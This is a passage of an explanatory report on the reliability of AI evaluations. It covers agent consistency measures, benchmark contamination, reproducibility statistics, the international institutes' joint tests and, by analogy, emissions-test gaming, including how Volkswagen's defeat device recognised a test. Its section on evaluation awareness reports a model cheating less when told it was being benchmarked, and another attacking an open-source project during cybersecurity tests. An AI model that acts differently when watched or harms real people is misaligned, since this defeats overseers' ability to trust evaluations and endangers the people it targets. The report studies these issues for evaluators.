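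This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that prompt wording made little difference on GPQA-Diamond, but Epoch AI varied the instructions around fixed multiple-choice questions, while Rabanser and colleagues rewrote the tasks themselves. An average can also hide changes in individual answers. If rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the average stays the same, even though the users affected by the ten new failures would notice them. Rabanser and colleagues' measure would miss these changes too, because it divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals.

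### How consistent are agents?

Suppose two agents each complete 60% of 100 customer-service tasks. The first always completes the same 60, so a company can send the remaining 40 to its staff. The second has a 60% chance of completing each task, so the company can't know in advance which ones to send. Princeton researchers made this point in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which asked NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

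Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures that separate such agents. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
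| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that would have to change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | Falls from 1 towards 0 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool names |
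| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between the agent's stated confidence and its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence (0 to 1) and outcome (0 or 1) |
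| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

The agent that always completes the same 60 tasks scores 1 on outcome consistency. The unpredictable agent would score 0.04 after a very large number of runs. With only five runs per task, as in the study, it would score about 0.23, because it will often complete a task four or five times out of five by luck. An agent that failed every task on every run would also score 1, so the measure is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

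Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One had 165 general research tasks. The other had 26 airline customer-service tasks, down from 50 because other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Calibration and compliance with the rules improved noticeably in recent models. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over that period, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the research tasks. The researchers left safety out of this measure because a rare disaster would barely change the average.

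The researchers also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Another explanation may be that weaker models fail the same hard tasks every time, which counts as consistency. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models ran at their providers' default settings, so random sampling adds to those models' variation. And the study used only 26 tasks and one scaffold, which is too little to support firm conclusions about customer service in general.

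Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models won't necessarily solve the problem, because higher accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and people keep giving models harder tasks. Kelly and colleagues' results support this argument, since the best models in late 2026 still had a gap on easy questions. How much the gap matters depends on the use. Variety is an advantage in brainstorming, and a programmer who reviews every suggestion can work with an assistant that is right 90% of the time. But an unsupervised agent that issues refunds with the same accuracy would make the wrong decision on about one request in ten.

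### Test questions in the training data

If a manufacturer designs its pipes to pass a published pressure test, the pipes really do withstand that pressure. A model that has memorised the answers to a science test, however, gets a higher score but may not understand science any better.

This is contamination, and it can happen without any intention to cheat. Developers collect training text from across the internet, which includes public benchmarks and the papers and discussions that quote them. Suppose a model has seen 100 of the 500 science questions with their answers. If it gets all of those right and 70% of the unfamiliar ones, it will score 76% instead of 70%. Nobody can correct for the extra six points without knowing which questions the model has seen, and even the developer may not know that.

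The answers to SWE-bench Verified were especially likely to end up in training data, since the open-source projects behind its tasks publish their fixes. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, but they do not cancel out. When a test accepts only one particular fix, a model that has memorized the published fix passes, while a model that works out an equally good one fails. As scores approach the maximum, such tasks probably make up a growing share of those still unsolved, so further gains could come largely from memorization.

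The International Network recommends keeping the questions, the answers or both private to reduce the risk. It adds that training on a benchmark's format can raise scores even if the model has never seen the questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote new prompts for their exam and released only about a fifth of them. However, outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a laboratory that tests a model through the developer's own service has to send the developer the questions. A private test therefore needs an agreement on what the developer may keep, and a supply of fresh questions.

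### When a model recognises a test

A model reads everything in a test prompt, and the prompt may look artificial. For example, the company in the scenario may have an odd name, or an unguarded password may be too convenient. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, which is the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If a model had perfect invariance, its results would still be sound even if it could recognise every test.

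The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release and discusses them in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The test was an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

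The figure rules out the assumption that this model is as unaware of testing as a steel bar is. It does not show that the model concluded each time that it was in a test, or that it acted differently as a result. There is also no matching figure for ordinary use, which is needed to judge how well the model can tell tests from real work. If it has the same thought in 90% of customers' tasks, it is suspicious in general and can hardly tell the two apart, whereas a figure of 5% would mean it can do so very well.

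Asking a model directly whether it is being tested is a better way to measure its ability to recognise tests than waiting for it to mention testing. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that two models could distinguish test scenarios from real deployment when prompted to. A model that never mentions testing may therefore still be able to recognise it.

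Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 examines more directly how awareness of a test affects behaviour. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scored how much this awareness had shaped what the model did. According to cheema, the judge linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the report gives almost no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A safety score can't be adjusted for test awareness without that information.

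Running the same task with and without a sign that it is a test can show whether a model behaves differently when tested. The LessWrong writer peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that gives models an opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This is direct evidence that one model behaved better when told about a test, though peralice calls the work very tentative. It used a single task and a line chosen because it had seemed the most revealing, so the size of the effect can't be assumed to hold for other tests.

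A model that recognises a test could also behave worse, if it decides that nothing in the test is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the attempted attack on an open-source project during AISI's cybersecurity tests. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people if the researchers asked it directly. A mistaken belief about the setting therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

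That advice seems right, and it implies that good and bad results deserve different weight. An agent that attacks people it has wrongly judged to be simulated could make the same mistake in deployment. Good behavior from an agent that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well. Evaluators can make this suspicion less likely. For example, AISI has built a tool that imitates a real deployment environment, but a more capable model may notice details that the tool's designers missed.

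### Differences of degree and of kind

Physical products are less fixed than their specifications suggest, so the contrast with models is easy to exaggerate. Steel bars from the same batch break at different forces, and bars can rust or weaken under repeated loads. The tensile test also destroys the bar, so builders never use the bars that the laboratory measured.

A file of weights is more stable than the service that runs it. The file does not age, anyone can copy it exactly, and a checksum shows whether two copies are identical. A laboratory that kept the file, the software and the hardware could test the same model again in ten years. The instability comes from that service and from the developer's freedom to replace the weights. Developers could reduce it a good deal by offering frozen versions and disclosing how they run them.

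Variation between runs is also a matter of degree. Engineers expect some random failure and set limits on it. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The best models in the exam by Kelly and colleagues got 2 to 4 percent of easy questions wrong on a single try. Those errors were mostly harmless and the comparison is loose, but a standard for unattended agents would have to deal with a far higher failure rate than aviation accepts.

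In the variety of its possible inputs, a model differs in kind from steel, because no physical law lets a tester infer how it will answer a question from its answers to similar ones. It differs from a self-driving car only in degree, and the car industry already has a document, ISO/PAS 21448, on failures that occur in unforeseen situations even though every component works as designed. Ordinary software can also fail on one input and work on the next, but programmers can usually find the faulty line, whereas nobody can yet read a model's weights that way.

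Contamination, which makes a test less reliable the more it is used, has no equivalent in testing pipes. School examinations have the same problem, so examiners write new papers every year.

Conventional products can also be built to recognise a test, as when some car makers fitted software that detected an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. But engineers wrote that software deliberately, and investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, including tests that did not exist during its training, and its developer may not know how to remove the ability. This is the clearest difference of kind between a model and a product with a fixed specification. Repeating a test that the model recognises does not help, because the extra runs only measure more precisely how it behaves in tests, and it may behave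 differently in use.

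## How far may two results differ and still agree?

Suppose two laboratories give the same model the same 500 science questions under the same protocol. One reports that the model answered 82% correctly, and the other reports 78%. One of them may have made a mistake, or the gap may be the ordinary variation found in any measurement. To tell which, we need to know how far apart two results usually fall when neither laboratory has made a mistake. Engineers worked out how to determine this for physical tests decades ago, and much of their method carries over to AI.

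### Tolerances in physical testing

The main standard is the multi-part ISO 5725. Its first part, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), splits accuracy into trueness and precision. A method has good trueness if the average of many results is close to the true value, and good precision if the results are close to one another. A kitchen scale that always reads two grams too high has good precision but poor trueness.

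ISO describes two extremes of precision, repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is the precision of results when everything that could influence them stays the same, as when one laboratory repeats a test with the same equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is their precision when some or all of those influences change, as when different laboratories run the test.

Suppose a laboratory breaks many steel bars from one batch, and the strengths it measures have a standard deviation of 3 megapascals (MPa). Suppose also that the long-run averages of different laboratories have a standard deviation of 4 MPa, because their machines and habits differ. If these two sources of variation are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so single results from different laboratories have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5 MPa.

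ISO's Part 6 gives the method for turning these figures into limits. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result. About 95% of differences fall within 1.96 of their standard deviations from zero, so the limit is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times the standard deviation of a single result. For the steel, the repeatability limit is 2.8 × 3, or 8.4 MPa, and the reproducibility limit is 2.8 × 5, or 14 MPa. A difference of 10 MPa is therefore suspicious within one laboratory but normal between two. A difference above the limit is a reason to look for a cause, but it does not prove an error, since about one pair in 20 exceeds the limit by chance.

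Unlike these limits, which apply to pairs of results, measurement uncertainty applies to a single result and describes the range in which the true value probably lies. A laboratory might report 450 ± 10 MPa, using twice the standard deviation of 5 MPa to cover about 95% of cases. The uncertainty should include every important source of error, even one that repeating the test would not reveal, such as a badly calibrated force gauge.

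ISO restricts the standard to methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, but the value may be calculated from many observations. A model's single right or wrong answer would not qualify, but a score averaged over 500 answers is close enough to continuous for the standard to be useful. ISO also assumes that everyone measures an identical item in the same way. A frozen file of weights meets this assumption better than an online service that the developer can update between tests.

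Trueness is harder to apply to AI testing. To check it, a laboratory needs an accepted reference value, which ISO says can come from scientific theory, an organisation that has certified the value, or a collaborative experiment. Without any of these, the reference is the average of a specified set of measurements. AI testers can measure precision fairly well, but they have little to check trueness against because there is no theoretical or certified value for how good a model is at science.

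### These 500 questions, or all questions like them

Before calculating the uncertainty of the 82%, the laboratory has to decide which kind of accuracy it is estimating. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these 500 questions, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark, of which the 500 are a sample. The best estimate may be 82% for both, but the uncertainty differs.

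Suppose a model always answers 360 of 500 questions correctly, always gets 40 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its expected score is (360 + 50)/500, or 82%. A question's variance from trial to trial is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of getting it right. This is 0.25 for the even-chance questions and zero for the rest, so the average within-item variance is 0.05.

If the laboratory repeats the test on these questions, only the results on the 100 uncertain ones can change. The number of these the model gets right has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25), or 5 questions, which is 1.0 percentage point of accuracy on the whole benchmark. This is the standard error with one trial per question.

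A different sample of 500 questions would not contain exactly 360 that the model always gets right, and generalised accuracy has to allow for this. *Beyond the Singular*, a 2025 paper on repeated generations, gives a formula that separates the two sources of error. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) divides the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = w/(nk) + b/n

Here n is the number of questions, k the number of trials per question, w the average variance between trials of the same question, and b the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. The total variance of one answer to a randomly chosen question is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.1476. Subtracting w = 0.05 leaves b = 0.0976.

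With one trial, the standard error of the generalised accuracy is √(0.1476/500), or about 1.7 points. Five trials reduce the within-item part from 0.05 to 0.01 and the standard error to √(0.1076/500), or about 1.5 points. The standard error of the benchmark accuracy includes only the within-item part, so five trials reduce it from 1.0 to √(0.05/2,500), or about 0.45 points.

Extra trials therefore measure the model's accuracy on these items much more precisely, but add little precision to the estimate of its accuracy on science questions in general. Even with unlimited trials, the generalised accuracy would have a standard error of 1.4 points. To reduce it further, a laboratory has to write more questions.

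It also has to run each question at least twice to estimate w. A wrong answer in a single trial doesn't show whether the model always fails the question or failed it by chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which deals with tests graded by model judges, similarly uses three runs because a single run cannot separate its random noise from some of the other variation.

The size of w depends on the kind of test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* reports that run-to-run noise is usually minimal on items scored right or wrong, because most models answer them the same way each time, and larger on summaries, code and essays. Agents can be inconsistent even on tasks scored as success or failure. In a joint test by government institutes, two models each attempted 79 cybersecurity tasks ten times. One model had both successes and failures on 49% of the tasks, and the other on 57%.

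### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. The models answered three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in many languages).

The researchers compared ordinary averages with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a kind of statistical model that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and uses them to predict the chance of a right answer. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses a close relative, in which the chance is:

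1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model with an ability of 2 would have an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2, and a 12% chance at difficulty 4. Once the difficulty is known, any remaining variation between trials of the same question is trial noise. The method also accounts for which models failed a question. A question that only weak models failed is probably easier than one that strong models failed just as often.

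The GLMM is "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, such as each language model's ability, with random ones. The question difficulties are random because the GLMM treats the questions as a sample from a wider class, which lets it estimate generalised accuracy.

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy figures for each language model but different uncertainties, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*. Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, this formula gave intervals that were much too wide. In the example above, it would give 1.7 points instead of the correct 1.0. The formula is valid for generalised accuracy, but running more trials gave narrower intervals, and the GLMM gave the narrowest.

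Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. One model in such a pair may be better at the benchmark's 198 questions, but there isn't good evidence that it is better at science questions of that kind. A leaderboard that ranks the two without specifying which accuracy it uses will mislead some readers.

The GLMM also showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question-writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so either people and models struggle with different things or the ratings were poor. On BIG-Bench Hard, the models that NIST compared scored about 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether logical arguments were valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent across repeated trials of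 the same question, but their success varied more between questions. A user could learn which table questions to avoid, whereas repeated attempts would be more useful on the logic task.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. A basic GLMM assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, that trials of the same question are independent, and that a question that is hard for one model is hard for all. The last assumption fails if one model has seen the answers in training. NIST points out that evaluators can check some assumptions against the data, and that the good results hold when the GLMM is well specified.

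### Adding the second laboratory

So far, the variation in the worked example has come only from the trials and the questions. Laboratories also differ in ways that their shared protocol did not fix, such as the software that reads the answers. Assume that these differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. The laboratories' scores on these 500 questions would still vary by that much even if each laboratory ran enough trials to average out chance.

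With one trial per question, the variation between results from different laboratories is √(2² + 1.0²), or 2.24 points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a reproducibility limit of about 6.3 points. The repeatability limit, for two runs in the same laboratory, is 2.8 × 1.0, or 2.8 points.

The results from the laboratories that reported 82% and 78% differ by four points, which is within the reproducibility limit, so they agree as well as one could expect. If a single laboratory had got both results, the gap would exceed the repeatability limit, and the laboratory should check whether the model or the software had changed.

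The calculation uses 1.0 point instead of 1.7 because both laboratories asked the same questions, so a lucky selection would raise both scores equally. If each drew its own 500 questions from the wider class, the limit would rise to about 7.4 points.

Five trials per question would only reduce the limit from 6.3 to 5.7 points, since most of the variation comes from the laboratories. More questions would not help much. *Ask Which, Not How Good* describes the same problem with model judges. If a judge tends to favour one system's answers, this bias averages out over more judges but not over more questions. For laboratories, the remedies are to specify the protocol more tightly or to average results from several of them.

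### Does 82% pass an 80% mark?

A buyer might require 80% accuracy, and the model scored 82%. Whether it passes depends on how the buyer treats the uncertainty.

The reference for such decisions is JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, whose members include ISO, IEC and other international bodies. JCGM 106 calls for a decision rule, a documented statement of how measurement uncertainty will factor into accepting or rejecting an item. The simplest rule is to accept anything that measures above the limit. Under this rule, a product whose true value is exactly on the limit has an even chance of passing.

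A stricter rule adds a guard band, a margin between the limit and the score a product needs to pass. A wider guard band means that fewer bad products pass but more good ones fail. The margin can also be on the other side of the limit. Police who measure a car at 101 km/h where the limit is 100 would usually not fine the driver, because they need to be confident that the driver broke the limit.

Suppose the buyer requires 80% accuracy with one-sided 95% confidence, so that a model whose true accuracy is exactly 80% passes only one time in 20. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If the requirement concerns science questions in general, the standard error is 1.72 points, and the guard band added to the 80% mark is 1.645 × 1.72, or 2.8 points. The model therefore needs a score of 82.8% to pass, and a score of 82% fails.

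If the pass should also hold regardless of which laboratory ran the test, the buyer has to include the variation between laboratories. The combined standard deviation is √(1.72² + 2²), or 2.64 points, so the guard band is 1.645 × 2.64, or 4.3 points. The required score is 84.3%.

But 82% would pass if the requirement concerned only these 500 questions in this laboratory, because the standard error would be 1.0 point and the required score 81.6%. Since the same score can pass or fail depending on the rule, the buyer should fix the rule before seeing the score. The table shows that five trials change the result little for the wider class of questions.

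| Quantity | One trial per question | Five trials per question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, these 500 questions | 1.0 point | 0.45 points |
| Standard error, wider class of questions | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Repeatability limit, same questions | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Reproducibility limit, same questions | 6.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Score needed for an 80% mark, sampling error only | 82.8% | 82.4% |
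| Score needed for an 80% mark, with laboratory variation | 84.3% | 84.1% |

The guard band disadvantages developers because some models that meet the buyer's requirement will fail the test. With a required score of 82.8%, a model with a true accuracy of 82% would fail about two times in three. It would need a true accuracy of about 85.7% to pass 95% of the time. A developer with a borderline model can ask for a longer test. With 2,000 questions, the required score falls to 81.4% if only sampling error is counted. With laboratory variation of 2 points, however, the required score cannot fall below 83.3%, no matter how many questions the test has.

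### The institutes' joint testing exercises

The 2 points in this example are an assumption. Measuring the real figure requires an interlaboratory study. ISO's 2025 edition of Part 2 describes the basic design, in which each laboratory makes several independent measurements of the same sample under repeatability conditions. The spread within laboratories gives the repeatability standard deviation, and the spread between their averages shows how much variation the differences between laboratories add. Part 2 also includes statistical tests for results that are too far from the others.

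The nearest equivalent in AI is a set of three exercises by the government institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran between October and November 2024. They tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight solved examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight.

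The American institute got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The institutes then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the answers and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Treating the three scores as an interlaboratory study gives a standard deviation of 3.4 points before the corrections and 0.9 after. The corresponding reproducibility limits are about 9.5 and 2.4 points. The worked example's 2.24 points lie between the two standard deviations, so the assumption is plausible, but three scores can't establish much more than that. The 95% interval around the 0.9 runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. The corrected figure also overstates the agreement, because the institutes had seen each other's results by then. Scores on GSM8K were also close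 to the maximum, which left little room for them to differ.

The institutes' scores differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. On F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, the British institute scored 73.3, the Singaporean 77.5 and the American 82.7. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts, and the American institute had spent extra time improving its own. The gap of more than nine points therefore shows the effect of different methods and does not measure how closely results agree when the same method is repeated.

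The February 2025 exercise had many more participants but less repetition. Institutes translated over 6,000 prompts to test the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). Singapore ran the models in all ten. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, with slightly different computing set-ups. In a parallel cybersecurity strand, the UK ran the tests and other members analysed the transcripts. Agreeing on prompts and software beforehand, which the network had not done in 2024, saved a good deal of time, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

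Human graders were also a source of variation. Some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, which is a problem of repeatability. In one case, an English and a French annotator disagreed about whether similar replies gave usable instructions for disabling copyright controls, which is a problem of reproducibility that running the model again would not reduce. The automatic judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese replies, the highest rate for any language.

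The exercise published in July 2025 tested agents. The United States did not take part, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). In the strand on fraud and data leaks, Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each language, and the other institutes mainly translated and graded. The better model passed 46% of the tasks on average. At that rate, the standard error for 156 tasks is about 4 percentage points.

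The cybersecurity strand came closer to an interlaboratory design. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, a similar set of puzzles. They aligned their baseline settings at ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and at most 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then changed different settings to see which ones affected the results.

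Changing the prompt, removing one tool and doubling the token limit made no substantial difference to success rates. Raising the temperature clearly lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, as expected from the formula above, because extra attempts reduce trial noise but not the differences between tasks.

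Seah and colleagues analysed these results with a statistical model related to NIST's GLMM. The best-fitting version had terms for the task, AI model, temperature, tools, prompts and number of tokens, but none for the institute. It therefore estimates the effects of the settings but not the differences between institutes.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no later published exercise by the whole network. Singapore and South Korea have since run a smaller joint exercise with 12 routine office and web tasks, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). A proper interlaboratory study would be easy to design. Ten laboratories could each run the same frozen model twice under one protocol and share no results until all had finished. The true standard deviation between laboratories could still be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one,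 but that range is much narrower than it would be with three laboratories.

### Stable properties instead of identical outputs

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes that standards define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. Under this definition, a model's sentences may change from run to run as long as its accuracy, or its rate of harmful replies, stays within a stated range. Software engineers often call a result reproducible only if a second run gives exactly the same output, but few language models on a busy service could meet that condition.

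Under their proposal, a laboratory first takes a baseline measurement with fixed software versions and seeds. It then varies the conditions in ways that reflect real use, such as rewording prompts or adding noise to inputs, and measures how much each property changes. It reports the variation it saw across runs and hardware, and confidence intervals for the measures that matter for safety. The developer must declare which parts of the system behave randomly and supply a test environment that others can run.

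This would bring AI into line with the testing of physical products. It would also give the reproducibility limit a clear use, since a standard could define "stable" as a difference smaller than that limit. Requiring identical outputs could do harm, because a developer could meet the requirement by fixing every seed for the test, even though its customers would use the model without fixed seeds.

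The definition leaves a lot to whoever writes the details. A developer that chooses mild variations will find its model stable. A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers, so a standard for a system that screens loan applications, for example, would have to include the consistency of individual decisions among the measured properties.

### What a larger sample cannot fix

All these calculations deal with random variation. If the test is biased, adding trials and laboratories only makes the wrong answer more precise. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called encrypt.txt, but the file's real name was encrypt.py. Seah and colleagues found the error by reading transcripts, and determined that it directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Any laboratory using the same files would have the same problem, so agreement between laboratories would not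 reveal it.

A test can also be free of mistakes and still measure the wrong thing. NIST gives the example of using accuracy on mathematics problems to support a claim about mathematical reasoning. The confidence interval around that accuracy does not cover the uncertainty about whether accuracy reflects reasoning ability.

A test may also be too short to reveal rare but severe failures. Suppose a laboratory sends a model 500 independent prompts and sees no dangerous reply. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 500 safe replies is (1 − p)^500, or approximately e^(−500p). This falls to 5% when 500p is about 3, so the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/500, or 0.6%. In general, after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

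For a service that handles a million similar requests a day, 0.6% would mean up to 6,000 dangerous replies daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure. A single failure among the 500 would raise the upper limit to about 0.95%. Running the same 500 prompts five times does not count as 2,500 independent trials, since a prompt that is safe once will probably be safe again. The rule also holds only if real requests resemble the test prompts, and an attacker will look for ones that don't. Testers who worry about rare failures therefore do better to search for them through red teaming, although this does not measure how often the failures would occur in ordinary use.

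A test provides less information when its questions are related. Suppose the 500 questions come from 100 scientific articles, with five questions on each. A model that misunderstands an article may get all five wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same article is 0.5, the variance of the score is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as it would be with 500 unrelated questions. The standard error for the wider class of questions rises from 1.7 to 3.0 points, and the score needed for the 80% mark, allowing only for sampling error, rises from 82.8% to 84.9%.

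A laboratory that knows which questions belong together can calculate the right standard error by treating each article as one unit, but it needs more articles to recover the missing information. It may not know, however, that the same person wrote several questions or that they all depend on the same trick. The calculated interval will then be too narrow, and a reader can't tell this from the scores.

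## What happened when products were built to pass a standard test?

A sound test can become biased once manufacturers know what it measures and design their products to do well on it. Car makers did this with emissions tests, and computer makers with speed benchmarks. Regulators and industry bodies have been trying to stop them for decades, so there is a good deal of evidence about which remedies work.

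### The laboratory cycle and the road

In a laboratory emissions test, a car drives in place on rollers, following a driving cycle that sets its speed at every moment, while instruments measure the exhaust. The American FTP-75 cycle imitates a city journey of 17.8 km with frequent stops and takes about 31 minutes, according to Contag, Li and colleagues' *How They Did It*. The conditions are public, so any independent laboratory can repeat the test.

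Europe tested cars using the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), last amended in the 1990s. The test produced each car's official figures for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, which are proportional to the fuel burned. In 2009 the EU set mandatory CO2 targets for manufacturers' new cars, with penalties for missing them. Average official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year, and then began falling by about 3% a year.

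Only part of this improvement occurred on the road. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), written for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official values with real fuel use for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. In 2001, new cars emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the test. In 2017, they emitted 39% more. A car with an official consumption of 5 litres per 100 km would therefore have used about 5.4 litres in 2001 and 7 litres in 2017. Official emissions fell by 30% over the period, but estimated real emissions fell by only 10%.

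Many of the records came from drivers who log their fuel use on websites and may not be typical. But the results from the main German website closely matched those from a survey designed to represent the German population, and the gap grew in all 15 sources of data. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were designing for the test.

Much of this was possible within the rules. Laboratories ran the test with the air conditioning off, for example. The rollers also have to imitate air resistance and friction, and manufacturers supplied figures for these forces that were lower than those independent laboratories measured. Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate that these figures accounted for more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory accounted for more than half. The estimates come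 from different studies, so the shares may overlap.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Volkswagen broke the law by selling diesel cars with software that turned on their full emission controls only during a test. The controls limited nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful to health, but methods of keeping a diesel engine's NOx low may burn more fuel, produce more soot or use up a fluid that the owner has to refill. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 of these cars were sold in the United States. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

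Contag and colleagues worked out how the software did this from the code of the engine computers and from technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If they were within set ranges, it switched to test mode. Most ordinary journeys met these conditions too.
2. It then recorded the time and the distance driven. Because an official cycle fixes the speed throughout, it also fixes how far the car has gone after any number of seconds. The software stored an upper and a lower bound on this distance for up to ten driving profiles.
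3. Once the car had strayed outside the bounds of every profile, the software switched to road mode, with weaker emission controls.
4. From 2009, some profiles included a check on the steering. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, the software ruled that profile out. A car on rollers does not need steering.

Volkswagen's software had to recognize every test, but it could sometimes mistake an ordinary journey for one, because the company lost little by leaving the emissions controls on. A much cruder rule had worked for General Motors in the early 1990s. Laboratories then tested cars with the air conditioning off, so some Cadillacs burned a richer, dirtier fuel mixture whenever it was on. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

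Contag and colleagues found potential defeat devices, the legal term for such mechanisms, in 406 of 926 versions of engine software. They also found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had created the device and that Volkswagen had enabled it. An inspector who examined only Volkswagen's own work could have missed the device.

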